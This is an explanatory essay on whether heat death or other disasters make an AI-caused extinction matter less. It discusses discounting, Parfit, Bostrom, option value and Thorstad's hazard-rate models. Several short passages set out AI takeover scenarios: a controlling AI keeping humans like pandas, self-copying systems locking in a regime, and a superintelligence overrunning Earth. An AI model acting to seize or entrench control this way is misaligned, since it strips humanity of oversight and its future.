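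This is why a reply to the argument from heat death should not rely too heavily on Kahane's argument. If astronomers discovered a million happy civilizations, humanity's significance would collapse under Danaher's second formula. But people here would have just as much to lose, and the work of a doctor or a safety engineer would be just as worth doing. Significance is a good guide for someone who has to decide which part of the universe to look after first, but people deciding what to do about AI can only affect this planet. The reply needs only what Kahane has shown, that a vast universe doesn't make us unimportant.

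### Discounting the end of the world

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, saw no reason to feel small beside the stars. "The stars may be large but they cannot think or love," he told the Apostles, a private discussion society, on 28 February 1925. He took the same attitude to time. The world will cool and everything will die, he said, but that is a long way off, and "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing" (reproduced in Dasgupta, 2023, *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*).

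Compound interest makes money grow by a fixed percentage each year. A discount rate does the reverse, reducing the weight given to a harm for each year it lies in the future. At 3% a year, a harm ten years away keeps 1/1.03^10 of its weight, or about 74%. A harm a thousand years away keeps about one part in seven trillion.

Economists disagree about the rate at which to discount future well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), William Nordhaus used 3% a year in his work on climate change in 1994, while Nicholas Stern used 0.1% in 2007. Over long periods, this difference greatly changes how much future well-being counts.

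| Years from now | Weight at 0.1% a year | Weight at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 74% |
| 100 | 90% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 1 part in 7 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^−434 | about 10^−12,837 |

At either discount rate, an AI catastrophe within the next decade keeps most of its weight, while the end of the stars has almost none. So anyone who discounts the future as economists do should worry a great deal about a one-in-ten chance of dying in the next ten years and hardly at all about heat death.

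However, discounting well-being has ugly consequences. At a discount rate of 3% a year, eight billion deaths ten years from now are equivalent to about six billion deaths today, and eight billion deaths in a thousand years are equivalent to about a thousandth of one death today. Hardly anybody believes that. Ramsey himself wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came from weakness of the imagination.

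Dasgupta reports an explanation from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao for why Ramsey said two such different things, and finds it entirely convincing. In 1925 Ramsey was describing how he personally felt about the future, and in 1928 he was asking how a whole society should treat it. People do care less about what is far away, and there is nothing wrong with admitting it, but it would be another matter for a government to give people less weight because they will be born later.

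A discount rate of zero does not justify relaxing about the risk either. The end of the universe then counts in full, but it happens whether or not humanity goes extinct early, so it cancels out of the comparison. The years that an early extinction would remove also count in full. With a high rate, nearly all of those years drop out of the calculation, leaving mainly the loss to people alive today and the generations just after them. The choice of rate changes the size of the loss, but no rate makes the near catastrophe unimportant because of the distant one.

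Even people who think every generation counts equally have one reason to discount the well-being of future people, which is that humanity may die out before those people exist. The *hazard rate* is the probability that a disaster strikes in a given period if it has not struck before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it acts exactly like a discount rate in a calculation of expected well-being. Stern chose 0.1% to allow for the possibility of extinction. But such a discount is a poor reason to ignore the danger that produces it. If AI is a large part of the hazard, making AI safer lowers the rate and gives the future more weight.

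Discounting is a way to calculate how much a future harm matters today. Ramsey finished with a better claim, which doesn't depend on that arithmetic: "Nor is the present less valuable because the future is blank."

### James and Russell

In 1910 the American historian Henry Adams published a book-length letter to his fellow teachers of history, using the second law of thermodynamics to argue that history is a long decline. His friend William James, the philosopher and psychologist, read it that June, two months before his own death, and wrote back that only its wit and learning impressed him. Delight Springs' *A real education* (2023) reproduces the exchange from Robert Richardson's biography of James.

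James did not dispute the physics, but objected that history is "the course of things before that terminus", so a historian cannot use the terminus to judge which events along the way were important. He wrote that a dinosaur's brain may use as much energy as a man's, but it can only move the dinosaur's muscles, while a man's brain can issue proclamations, write books and describe Chartres Cathedral. Because what matters to history is how somebody uses the energy, James concluded that the second law is "wholly irrelevant" to history.

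"Wholly" is too strong, because the supply of usable energy limits how much history there can be, and a smaller supply would mean fewer books and cathedrals. This limit is a reason to use the time well, or to avoid throwing it away, but it doesn't support the idea that the books were never worth writing. James also pointed out that nothing in physics prevents the last age before the end from being the happiest.

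Bertrand Russell was much more troubled by the end of the universe, at least when he was young. In his 1903 essay *A Free Man's Worship*, he wrote that people must build their lives on "unyielding despair". By 1927 he was much less gloomy. In his lecture *Why I Am Not a Christian*, he still accepted that life on Earth would die out, but he said that nobody really worries much about what will happen millions of years from now, and suggested that people who think they do may just have bad digestion.

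Bertrand Russell had believed since the early 1900s that the universe would eventually destroy everything people had made, but he still worried a great deal about what might happen within his own lifetime. In 1955 he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. He became the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in 1958, and in 1961, at 89, he spent a week in prison for his part in anti-nuclear protests.

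Russell's life doesn't settle the philosophical question, but it is hard to find any inconsistency in his views. He thought that humanity would end and that it would be a disaster if it ended soon. Parents similarly know that their children will die someday, and would do almost anything to protect them.

### Why the near end disturbs people more

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His mother takes him to a doctor, who tells him that this will not happen for billions of years and that we have to try to enjoy ourselves while we're here. The doctor's advice sounds like "relax and enjoy the ride", but his reassurance depends on the end being far off, so it would not apply to an end that was close.

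The philosopher Samuel Scheffler noticed that this joke depends on the end being far away. In an interview carried by Central Florida Public Media, *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013), he said it seems comical for Alvy to skip his homework because the universe will end in billions of years, but if it were going to end in 10 or 20 years, "Alvy might have a point".

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, used the word "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asked his audience to imagine that they would live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died. He expected most people to find this devastating, even though their own lives would be no shorter. In a related case, which he took from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people become unable to have children, but nobody dies early.

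Scheffler thought that such news would also undermine much of what people do. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he had in mind that people might see less reason to continue a project, care less about it, and stop believing it was worthwhile. The most affected projects are those that may not succeed until long after the people working on them have died, such as the search for a cure for cancer. His explanation is that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so people who love a language, a science or a city want it to outlast them.

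If he is right, an expected extinction harms people before it happens, including those who would have died of old age first. People who are indifferent to extinction therefore overlook a harm that can be hard to notice, because they make many of their plans without realizing that they are counting on somebody being around to benefit.

This creates a puzzle about the distant end, because human life will stop at some point however well things go. In his Boston Review piece on Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston distinguishes the thought that we are living in the last days from the thought that there will be a last day, either of which might demoralize us. Most films about the end of the world concern the first thought, while Alvy is upset by the second. Nearly everyone who has thought about the distant end shares the attitude of Edmonds (2025), who accepts in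 *Thought experiment 13* that the Sun will run out of fuel in a few billion years and says this is not stopping him from writing his article.

People may be calm about an end billions of years away only because they are bad at imagining that much time. If so, Alvy is the only person in the doctor's office who is thinking clearly. One argument seems to support him. It assumes that each generation's lives have value only if the next generation's do. The last generation has no successors, so its lives have no value. The lives of the generation before it therefore have no value either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, including ours.

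The reasoning fails if the dependence is only partial, as it is in Scheffler's own examples. Relieving pain, looking after a friend and listening to music would all still have a point for the last generation. Their lives would still contain a good deal of value, so there would be no total loss of value to pass back to earlier generations.

Projects that depend on the future need only a limited amount of it. A cancer researcher may need fifty years, and someone trying to keep a language alive may hope for a thousand, but nobody is working on anything that requires a hundred trillion. An end in ten years would defeat nearly all of these projects, while an end in a billion years would defeat none of them. People therefore have a good reason to react differently to the two, and doing so is not a failure of imagination.

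But this justifies the difference only for the projects of people now alive. If an asteroid were due in 5,000 years, almost every present project would have time to succeed, and most people would probably feel little about it, but the loss could still be enormous. How disturbed people feel is a fair measure of what an early end would do to their own lives, but not of everything else it would prevent.

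Susan Wolf, replying to Scheffler in the book of his lectures, doubted that people facing an imminent end ought to despair. She thought they might lose heart at first but could recover, because they would still have one another to comfort and care for. She also used the case of Alvy to support this view. Most of us are confident that the distant end doesn't make our activities pointless. If that confidence is justified, perhaps people who learned that the end was near could come to see that their activities still had a point.

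Wolf's suggestion is attractive as advice for people who can do nothing about the asteroid. She may well be right that they could live good lives, although they would have to give up some things they cared about and could reasonably lament this even if they found other things to do. But this doesn't show that the impact would be no great loss, since people can recover from a bereavement and still be right that it was terrible.

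Scheffler's stories also differ from the case of AI in that he stipulates that the asteroid will hit, whereas nobody knows that AI will kill everyone. Even Hubinger's estimate, which is among the more alarming ones, leaves a large chance that it will not. A child who hears that figure still has good reason to do homework, since in all likelihood there will be a future in which to use it. Adults who hear it can do more than decide how to spend the time that remains, which was all Scheffler's audience could do.

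## How much is lost if humanity ends early instead of late?

If AI killed everyone ten years from now, the loss would include everything of value that people would otherwise have done and enjoyed before humanity ended anyway. Heat death limits that loss, but a short calculation shows that the limit reduces it very little.

### Adding up the missing years

Call the year of the early end t, and the latest year in which humanity could still exist T. If v(s) is the value that humanity would have realized in year s, then

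loss = v(t) + v(t + 1) + … + v(T)

If an average year is worth v̄, this comes to roughly v̄ × (T − t).

Heat death, or whatever else finally makes survival impossible, enters the formula only as T. A finite T makes the loss finite, but it makes the loss close to zero only if T is close to t. If humanity ends in ten years and T is a billion years away, about how long the Earth should stay habitable, the loss is 999,999,990 average years. If physicists discovered that the universe would end in eleven years, the loss would be one average year. The loss could also be zero if the missing years would have contained as much bad as good. Some people think they might, but their reasons have nothing to do with heat death.

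Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats the same sum as the area under a curve, with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment as the height. The method works for many theories of value, including those that count art or knowledge as well as happiness, as long as value from different times can sensibly be added up. One exception is the theory that only the average well-being of everyone who ever lives matters. On that theory, an early end is bad only if later lives would have been better than average.

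Ord argues that the whole future could be worth far more than the present century because it contains many more centuries, and each might be better than ours. A typical species lasts about a million years, or ten thousand centuries. If humanity lasted that long and the average future century were ten times as good as this one, the future would be worth 100,000 times as much as this century.

Humanity may not last until T. Other dangers add to the hazard rate, which makes the expected loss smaller. The philosopher David Thorstad has modeled how much smaller.

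The same calculation applies to individuals. If nobody can live past 100, someone who dies at 20 loses up to 80 years, while someone who dies at 80 loses at most 20. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) compares the poet John Keats, who died in his mid-twenties, with Leo Tolstoy, who died at 82. Both will be dead forever, but Keats lost more because he missed many years of life that Tolstoy had.

Nagel also doubts that a loss matters less because it is inevitable. If we were all certain to die after six months of physical agony, he points out, the certainty would not make the agony less unpleasant. He is less sure whether missing out on something impossible can be a misfortune, since being nearly blind is not a misfortune for a mole. If it can't be, nobody needs to mourn the years after heat death, but an early extinction would still take away years that humanity could have had.

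Our species is about 300,000 years old. If it lasts a million years, it is now like a 24-year-old who will live to 80. If it lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable, it is more like a nine-day-old baby.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Parfit (1984) asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
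3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which step down is bigger. He thought most people would choose the step from peace to the war that kills 99%. If we count only deaths, they are right. With today's population, that war would kill about 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 80 million more.

Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much bigger. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second, and a war that killed everyone would take away the rest. Even a future of only a million years would contain ten trillion lives, compared with the extra 80 million deaths, if a billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a century.

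Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count all the happiness future people would have had. Others think the sum of happiness has little value, but care about science, art and progress toward a just world. Parfit thought the greatest achievements of these kinds were still to come. He had particularly high hopes for ethics without religion, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

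The comparison assumes that the surviving 1% could eventually rebuild. If they couldn't, the second outcome would be nearly as bad as the third. Survivors of an AI takeover might be unable to rebuild, because the systems that defeated them would still be there.

Parfit's argument doesn't require humanity to last forever. His figure of a billion years is an estimate of how long the Earth will remain habitable, so he used a natural end to show how much would be lost if humanity ended sooner.

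### Indifference, haste and caution

Joseph Conrad concluded from the eventual death of the universe that humanity's fate was not worth worrying about. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the same physics but saw an enormous waste of resources, because stars throughout the universe are burning fuel that an advanced civilization could have used to support happy lives.

Bostrom estimated how many lives would be lost through delay in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so if each person lived that long, every second of delay would mean about 10^23 ÷ (3 × 10^9), or more than ten trillion, lives lost. The figure would be far higher if computers could run simulated human minds. Bostrom supposed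 that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a brain takes about 10^17. This gives about 10^29 lives lost per second.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first, even though these figures seem to support developing technology as fast as possible. He wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

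Suppose the stars remain useful for a billion years. Delaying their use by 10 million years would then waste 1% of their total value, the same amount gained by raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. A ten-year pause in AI development would waste only one hundred-millionth of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by more than one in a hundred million.

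Bostrom's population figures are guesses, but they don't affect this comparison, because the number of lives per year appears on both sides and cancels out. The length of the possible future does affect it. If humanity had only a thousand years available, a percentage point would be worth ten years of delay. The calculation also takes the impersonal view. Someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry, because many of them will die of old age during a long delay. Bostrom returned to that conflict in 2026.

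So people have used the same physical fact to argue for indifference, haste and caution. Ord's framework helps explain when haste makes sense. Suppose that this year is worth 1 unit of value and a year at the end of human history will be worth 10. If we could bring all progress forward by one year while the end date stayed the same, humanity would skip a year worth 1 and gain an extra year worth 10, for a net gain of 9. But if progress also brought the end forward by a year, humanity would skip this year without gaining another, for a net loss of 1.

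The stars will die at the same time however fast humanity progresses, but a catastrophe caused by a new technology may come sooner if progress speeds up. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that the case for speeding up progress in general is weak while we don't know which kind of end humanity will meet. He suggests instead speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others. With AI, that could mean learning how to control powerful systems before learning how to build them.

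### Keeping the choice open

Because people can end a delay whenever they like but can't undo an extinction, waiting also has what economists call *option value*, the value of being able to choose later, when you know more.

Suppose that people can build superintelligence now or spend some time testing first. There is a 90% chance that it would be safe and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone. A future with safe superintelligence is worth 100 if they build it now and 98 if they build it later, because waiting loses some of the value. A future without superintelligence is worth 50, and extinction is worth 0. These numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works.

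| Choice | If it is safe (90%) | If it is unsafe (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Wait, and learn whether it is safe | 98 | 50 | 93.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing and build anyway | 98 | 0 | 88.2 |
| Build now, if mistakes were reversible | 100 | 50 | 95 |

Waiting beats building now because people who learn that the system is unsafe can decide not to build it. Compared with waiting and learning nothing, having this choice adds 5 units, more than the delay takes away. Waiting is worthwhile in the example because the mistake is permanent. In the last row, people could switch off a dangerous system and return to life without it, so building at once would be the best choice.

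In this example, waiting is worse than building now if people learn nothing from the tests. If the tests would detect an unsafe system only half the time, the expected value of waiting falls to 90.7, barely above the 90 for building now. A pause is therefore easier to justify if researchers have a realistic plan for using the time. The pause also has to bind everyone who could build the system, not just one company.

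### Permanent losses without extinction

Humanity could survive and still lose most of what its future might have held. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of an AI that takes control and creates a nearly worthless future but preserves human beings, much as people have preserved giant pandas. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be another example.

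In the past, dictators died and their successors changed course. The paper explains how AI could prevent such changes. An AI system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed. Even without a world government, groups that settled different star systems might be able to hold them forever, because attacking across such distances would be very difficult. The paper calls this *lock-in* and describes it as at least as likely as extinction this century.

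Permanent losses can also be fairly small in any one year. Suppose that terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century, and that a strong world government would remove this risk. The government would also permanently make civilization more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. If the best available future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100, or 99, while accepting it has a value of 95. Someone following a rule to avoid only existential catastrophe would accept the government, even though this makes the future worse in expectation.

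Bostrom has proposed such a rule, which he calls Maxipok. He defends it partly by suggesting that sufficiently good civilizations would tend to keep improving until they were close to the best possible, so most futures would be either very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what was morally right and not care. Different groups might also divide up the universe, and only some would use their share well.

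The paper argues convincingly that survival isn't all that matters, but it is less convincing about how long a bad constitution would last. No human institution has lasted more than a tiny fraction of a billion years, so the claim depends on machines that nobody has built. Ord points out that an improvement is permanent only if people would not have made it later anyway, which is hard to guarantee. We can be much more confident that extinction is permanent.

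*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends protecting against lock-in by postponing irreversible decisions. For example, governments could temporarily ban space settlement or require major treaties to expire unless countries renew them. Someone who relaxes because humanity will probably survive in some form is ignoring the losses that lock-in could cause.

### People who will never be born

Most of the loss in Parfit's comparison is lives that never begin, and some philosophers deny that anyone can suffer such a loss. Nagel grants that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for him or for the world, but says it was not a misfortune for the children he never had, because there was nobody for it to happen to.

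Nagel is probably right about that, but an empty future could still be worse than a full one. He was asking what a person loses by dying, and he set aside whether a life has any objective value. A world without Beethoven's music would be worse even if nobody in it knew what they were missing.

To get from Nagel's point to indifference, we need the further principle that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Parfit (2017) noted that, on this principle, it would be no worse if everyone alive chose to have no children and human history ended as a result. He called principles of this kind "deeply mistaken", given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years.

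People who accept the principle could accept this consequence too. Parfit's earlier book contains a harder case for them. A risky energy policy might cause a catastrophe in the distant future. But a policy on that scale changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive would not have existed without it. If their lives are worth living despite the catastrophe, the policy is worse for nobody. Parfit was sure there was a moral objection to the policy, but admitted he had not found the principle that would explain it.

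The impersonal view also has unwelcome consequences. If we just add up everyone's well-being, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one in which everybody thrives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Both views have serious problems, so it would be rash to be certain either that unborn people count for nothing or that they count as much as the living.

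### Would a long future be good?

Missing out on a long future is a loss only if that future would have been good on balance. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) questions whether anyone can know this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' forecasts of politics and economics were little better than chance after five years, while arguments about extinction often depend on what life will be like in a hundred million years. The paper argues that if we are completely ignorant about the distant future, we should treat a wonderful one and an equally terrible one as equally likely. Their values then cancel out, and the expected value of the long future is zero.

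This goes too far, because Tetlock's experts were trying to predict particular events, and it takes much less knowledge to expect that people with the power to change their circumstances will usually try to improve them. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, we can expect some people in the future to try to create as much good as possible, and far fewer to try to create as much bad as possible.

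But people who make their own lives better can also make others suffer. *Axiological Cluelessness* points to farmed animals, many of which may have lives worse than no life at all, and future digital minds could fare just as badly. The paper also considers the case where we have a slight idea of how the future will go. In its example, 10^16 years of human life lie ahead, and preventing extinction by disease compares well with the best health charities even if the future has only a 50.1% chance of being mostly good.

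The future could also be bad overall. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the possibility that there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad it can be. For example, a happy civilization in one solar system might already be nearly as good as a future can get, while ten times as many people in torment might always be ten times as bad. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future would then be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of it would outweigh all the good humanity might achieve.

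The paper presents this as a problem for one defense of Maxipok, and few people would accept that a one-in-10^22 chance should decide the matter. Still, some people fear that the future will contain more suffering than happiness, and they might see human extinction as a relief. But the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted in *Axiological Cluelessness*, observe that in some AI scenarios a long-lasting civilization will exist whether or not humanity survives. If the machines that replaced us could suffer, or could make other beings suffer, human extinction would not end suffering. A pessimist therefore has a strong reason to care about which AI systems people build.

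### Eight billion people

Even if the distant future counts for nothing, extinction would cut short the lives of the roughly eight billion people alive now. If each of them loses 50 years on average, which is the figure *Axiological Cluelessness* uses, the total loss is 400 billion years of life. Neither Nagel's point about Beethoven's children nor ignorance about the year 1,000,000 reduces this number.

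Bostrom made a similar estimate in 2003, using a population of about six billion and assuming an average loss of 40 years. He thought that if existing people had no real chance of living to see space settled, someone who cared only about those people should regard existential risk as very important but weigh it against poverty, hunger and disease.

Someone could still deny the loss by holding that death is never bad for the person who dies. The Greek philosopher Epicurus is usually credited with the argument that death can't harm us while we are alive, because it hasn't happened, or afterwards, because we are no longer there. Nagel answers with the case of an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him in the state of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, but he has suffered a terrible misfortune, because he lost the life he would otherwise have had. The same is true of people who die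 suddenly and never know what they lost.

The amount at stake is large enough to justify serious spending. *Axiological Cluelessness* puts the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected four billion years of life among people now living. At that price, the reduction would be worth up to $400 billion to someone who ignored every future generation, though this doesn't show that anyone knows how to buy it.

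Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments should rely on standard cost-benefit analysis. Arguments about the distant future, they say, would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and no democratic government could adopt that as policy. They find that the standard analysis already supports spending much more than governments now do on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

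## If other disasters will probably end humanity anyway, is reducing AI risk worth less?

Heat death is too remote to reduce the loss from an early extinction by much, but a nuclear war or an engineered plague could come far sooner. Someone who expects one of them to end humanity within a few centuries can agree that extinction would be terrible and still ask why AI deserves special effort. If humanity survives AI but dies in a pandemic in 2300, avoiding the AI catastrophe will have gained it less than three centuries.

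This argument is much better than the one from heat death, because the end it relies on is close enough to matter. Thorstad develops it mathematically in *High risk, low reward*, against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. He argues that the first belief undermines the second.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad begins with a model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and in every century humanity faces the same hazard rate, r. An existential catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

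V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to 4v, or four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it comes to 999v.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the value of everything after it. The gain is therefore

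fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on the hazard rate. At 20% risk, a 10% cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. At 0.1% risk, the same cut adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, but survival is worth a thousand centuries. The gain in both cases is a tenth of a century's value, or 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century, because the risk would return to its old level in the next.

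If a is the part of the total risk r that comes from AI, and v is the value of a century, then removing the AI risk for this century is worth a × v/r, or AI's share of the risk multiplied by the value of a century. Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10% and the total at one in six, so on his figures removing the AI risk would be worth 0.6v. If other dangers raised the total to 50%, removing it would be worth only 0.2v, so the argument from other disasters works to that extent.

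How much the other disasters reduce the value of lowering AI risk depends on how dangerous they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI and economic growth, concludes that the existential risk from AI appears to be several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and similar threats. If so, AI's share of the total risk is close to 1 and the other dangers hardly matter. Ord would not go that far, since he puts the risk from engineered pandemics alone at about 3%, but he also thinks AI is the largest single danger.

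Ignoring this effect can make a program look far more cost-effective than it is. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworked a published calculation about a $250 billion program that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. The original calculation assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and in its most favorable version the program saved a year of life for 12.5 cents. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20% a century and assumed that the program would help only in this century, the cost per year of life rose 2,000-fold to $250.

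### Changing the assumptions

A cut from 20% to 10% may be much harder to achieve than a cut from 2% to 1%, so it might seem fairer to compare equal percentage-point reductions. That comparison further weakens the case of the people Thorstad is criticizing. An absolute reduction of f is worth fv/r, so taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v.

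Later centuries might also be better than this one, because more people will be alive or because they will live better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. Under linear growth the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the first, under quadratic growth a hundred times, and under cubic growth a thousand times. Cubic growth is roughly what would happen if people spread through space in every direction at a constant speed. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth the following:

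| Risk per century | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |

With any of these kinds of growth, a cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher, because humanity is less likely to survive to the good centuries. Thorstad also cautions against assuming cubic growth, because demographers expect the population to shrink.

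But growth need not be gradual. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that advanced technology might create enormous amounts of well-being in a short time, so even a doomed species could have a lot to lose. Suppose that every century after this one is a thousand times as valuable. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% would then be worth about 80v instead of 0.1v. The thousandfold jump is invented, but people who expect superintelligence to transform the economy within decades can't consistently assume that later centuries will be like this one.

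Work done now might also make later centuries safer. Cutting every century's risk by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At 20% risk per century, a 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, though it is hard to imagine an institution that could sustain a 90% cut for thousands of years.

### Adding a cosmic end

Thorstad's sum goes on forever, but the Earth will not stay habitable forever. If humanity must end after N centuries, the sum becomes

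V = v(1 − r)/r × [1 − (1 − r)^N]

The fixed end removes a fraction of the original total equal to the probability that humanity would still be alive when the end came, (1 − r)^N.

A billion years is 10 million centuries. At a risk of 0.1% a century, the chance of lasting that long is about 10^−4345, so a cosmic end at that point removes almost none of the future's expected value. The end matters only if the risk is far lower. At one in ten million a century, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 37%, and the fixed end removes 37% of the expected value. It also reduces the gain from cutting this century's risk from fv to 0.63fv.

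So it is hard to use both other disasters and the cosmic end as reasons to relax about AI risk. If other disasters are likely, humanity will almost certainly be gone long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, so the cosmic end doesn't shorten its future. If they are so unlikely that the cosmic end matters, humanity can expect to last for millions of centuries, and an AI catastrophe would take away nearly all of that time.

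Thorstad uses the same arithmetic against a figure from Bostrom. If a billion people lived on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. At a risk of 20% a century, the expected number is four billion. To have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting the full billion years, humanity would have to get the risk below about two in a million per century.

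### The time of perils

These results depend heavily on a constant hazard rate, and many people who worry about extinction think it won't stay constant. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilizations might go through such a phase after discovering technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines how the case for prioritizing existential risk can depend on this hypothesis.

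Suppose that the danger lasts for n centuries at a rate r and then falls to a lower rate, q. A safe future is worth S = v(1 − q)/q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^n] + fr(1 − r)^(n−1) × S

The first part is the extra value that people can expect during the dangerous period, and it is never more than v. The second part is the increase in the chance of getting through that period, multiplied by the value of the safe future beyond it. Thorstad calculates the total for a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century:

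| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period has to be both short and followed by real safety. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should try hard to survive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would be better off trying to enjoy the time left.

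Superintelligence might make the dangerous period short. Once people have AI systems they can trust, those systems could help check later ones, so the hardest part of the AI problem might need solving only once. Trusted systems could also design vaccines, detect new pathogens early and help countries verify arms treaties. Some people expect a single AI-backed authority to manage all the remaining risks. If AI is the last great danger and the risk drops after this century, n is 1. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth 200v if the risk in each later century is 0.01%.

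*The Economics of p(doom)* leaves open whether advanced AI would raise or lower the risk from other disasters. An AI that can design vaccines could probably also design a plague, and a single authority powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe might become a permanent dictatorship. Thorstad leaves AI out of his paper because the topic is too large, so his doubts concern other ways humanity might become safe.

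His general worry is that the case for high risk today counts against low risk tomorrow. If the danger comes from powerful new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still, we might expect the danger to grow. He then considers three reasons for optimism:

- Humanity might become wiser and more united. But a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it cared about everybody, and the hypothesis needs risk to fall by much more than that.
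- Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they do on the environment. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which this eventually drives risk toward zero. However, the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas AI and engineered pathogens come from advances in technology. Research on safety can also create risks, since people who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can steer one toward it.
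- People might settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand a century. Colonists on Mars would be little protection against a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

Thorstad is persuasive about Mars, and nobody has shown that wisdom will grow fast enough. These doubts leave the hypothesis unproven, but they don't show that it is very improbable. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has replied that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. In the table, a 1% chance of the bottom-left figure adds 1.6v to the expected value, sixteen times the 0.1v that a 10% cut is worth under constant risk.

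Thorstad answered in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that nobody is entitled to give the time of perils hypothesis a 1% chance without an argument. The hypothesis combines the claims that risk is startlingly high now, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He pointed out that anyone can invent a dramatic future, such as one in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and that it would be silly to give each of them a 1% chance. Yetter-Chappell responded that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. He added that his 1% was an illustration, and that Thorstad's paper had called the arguments "inconclusive" as if that were enough to dismiss the hypothesis.

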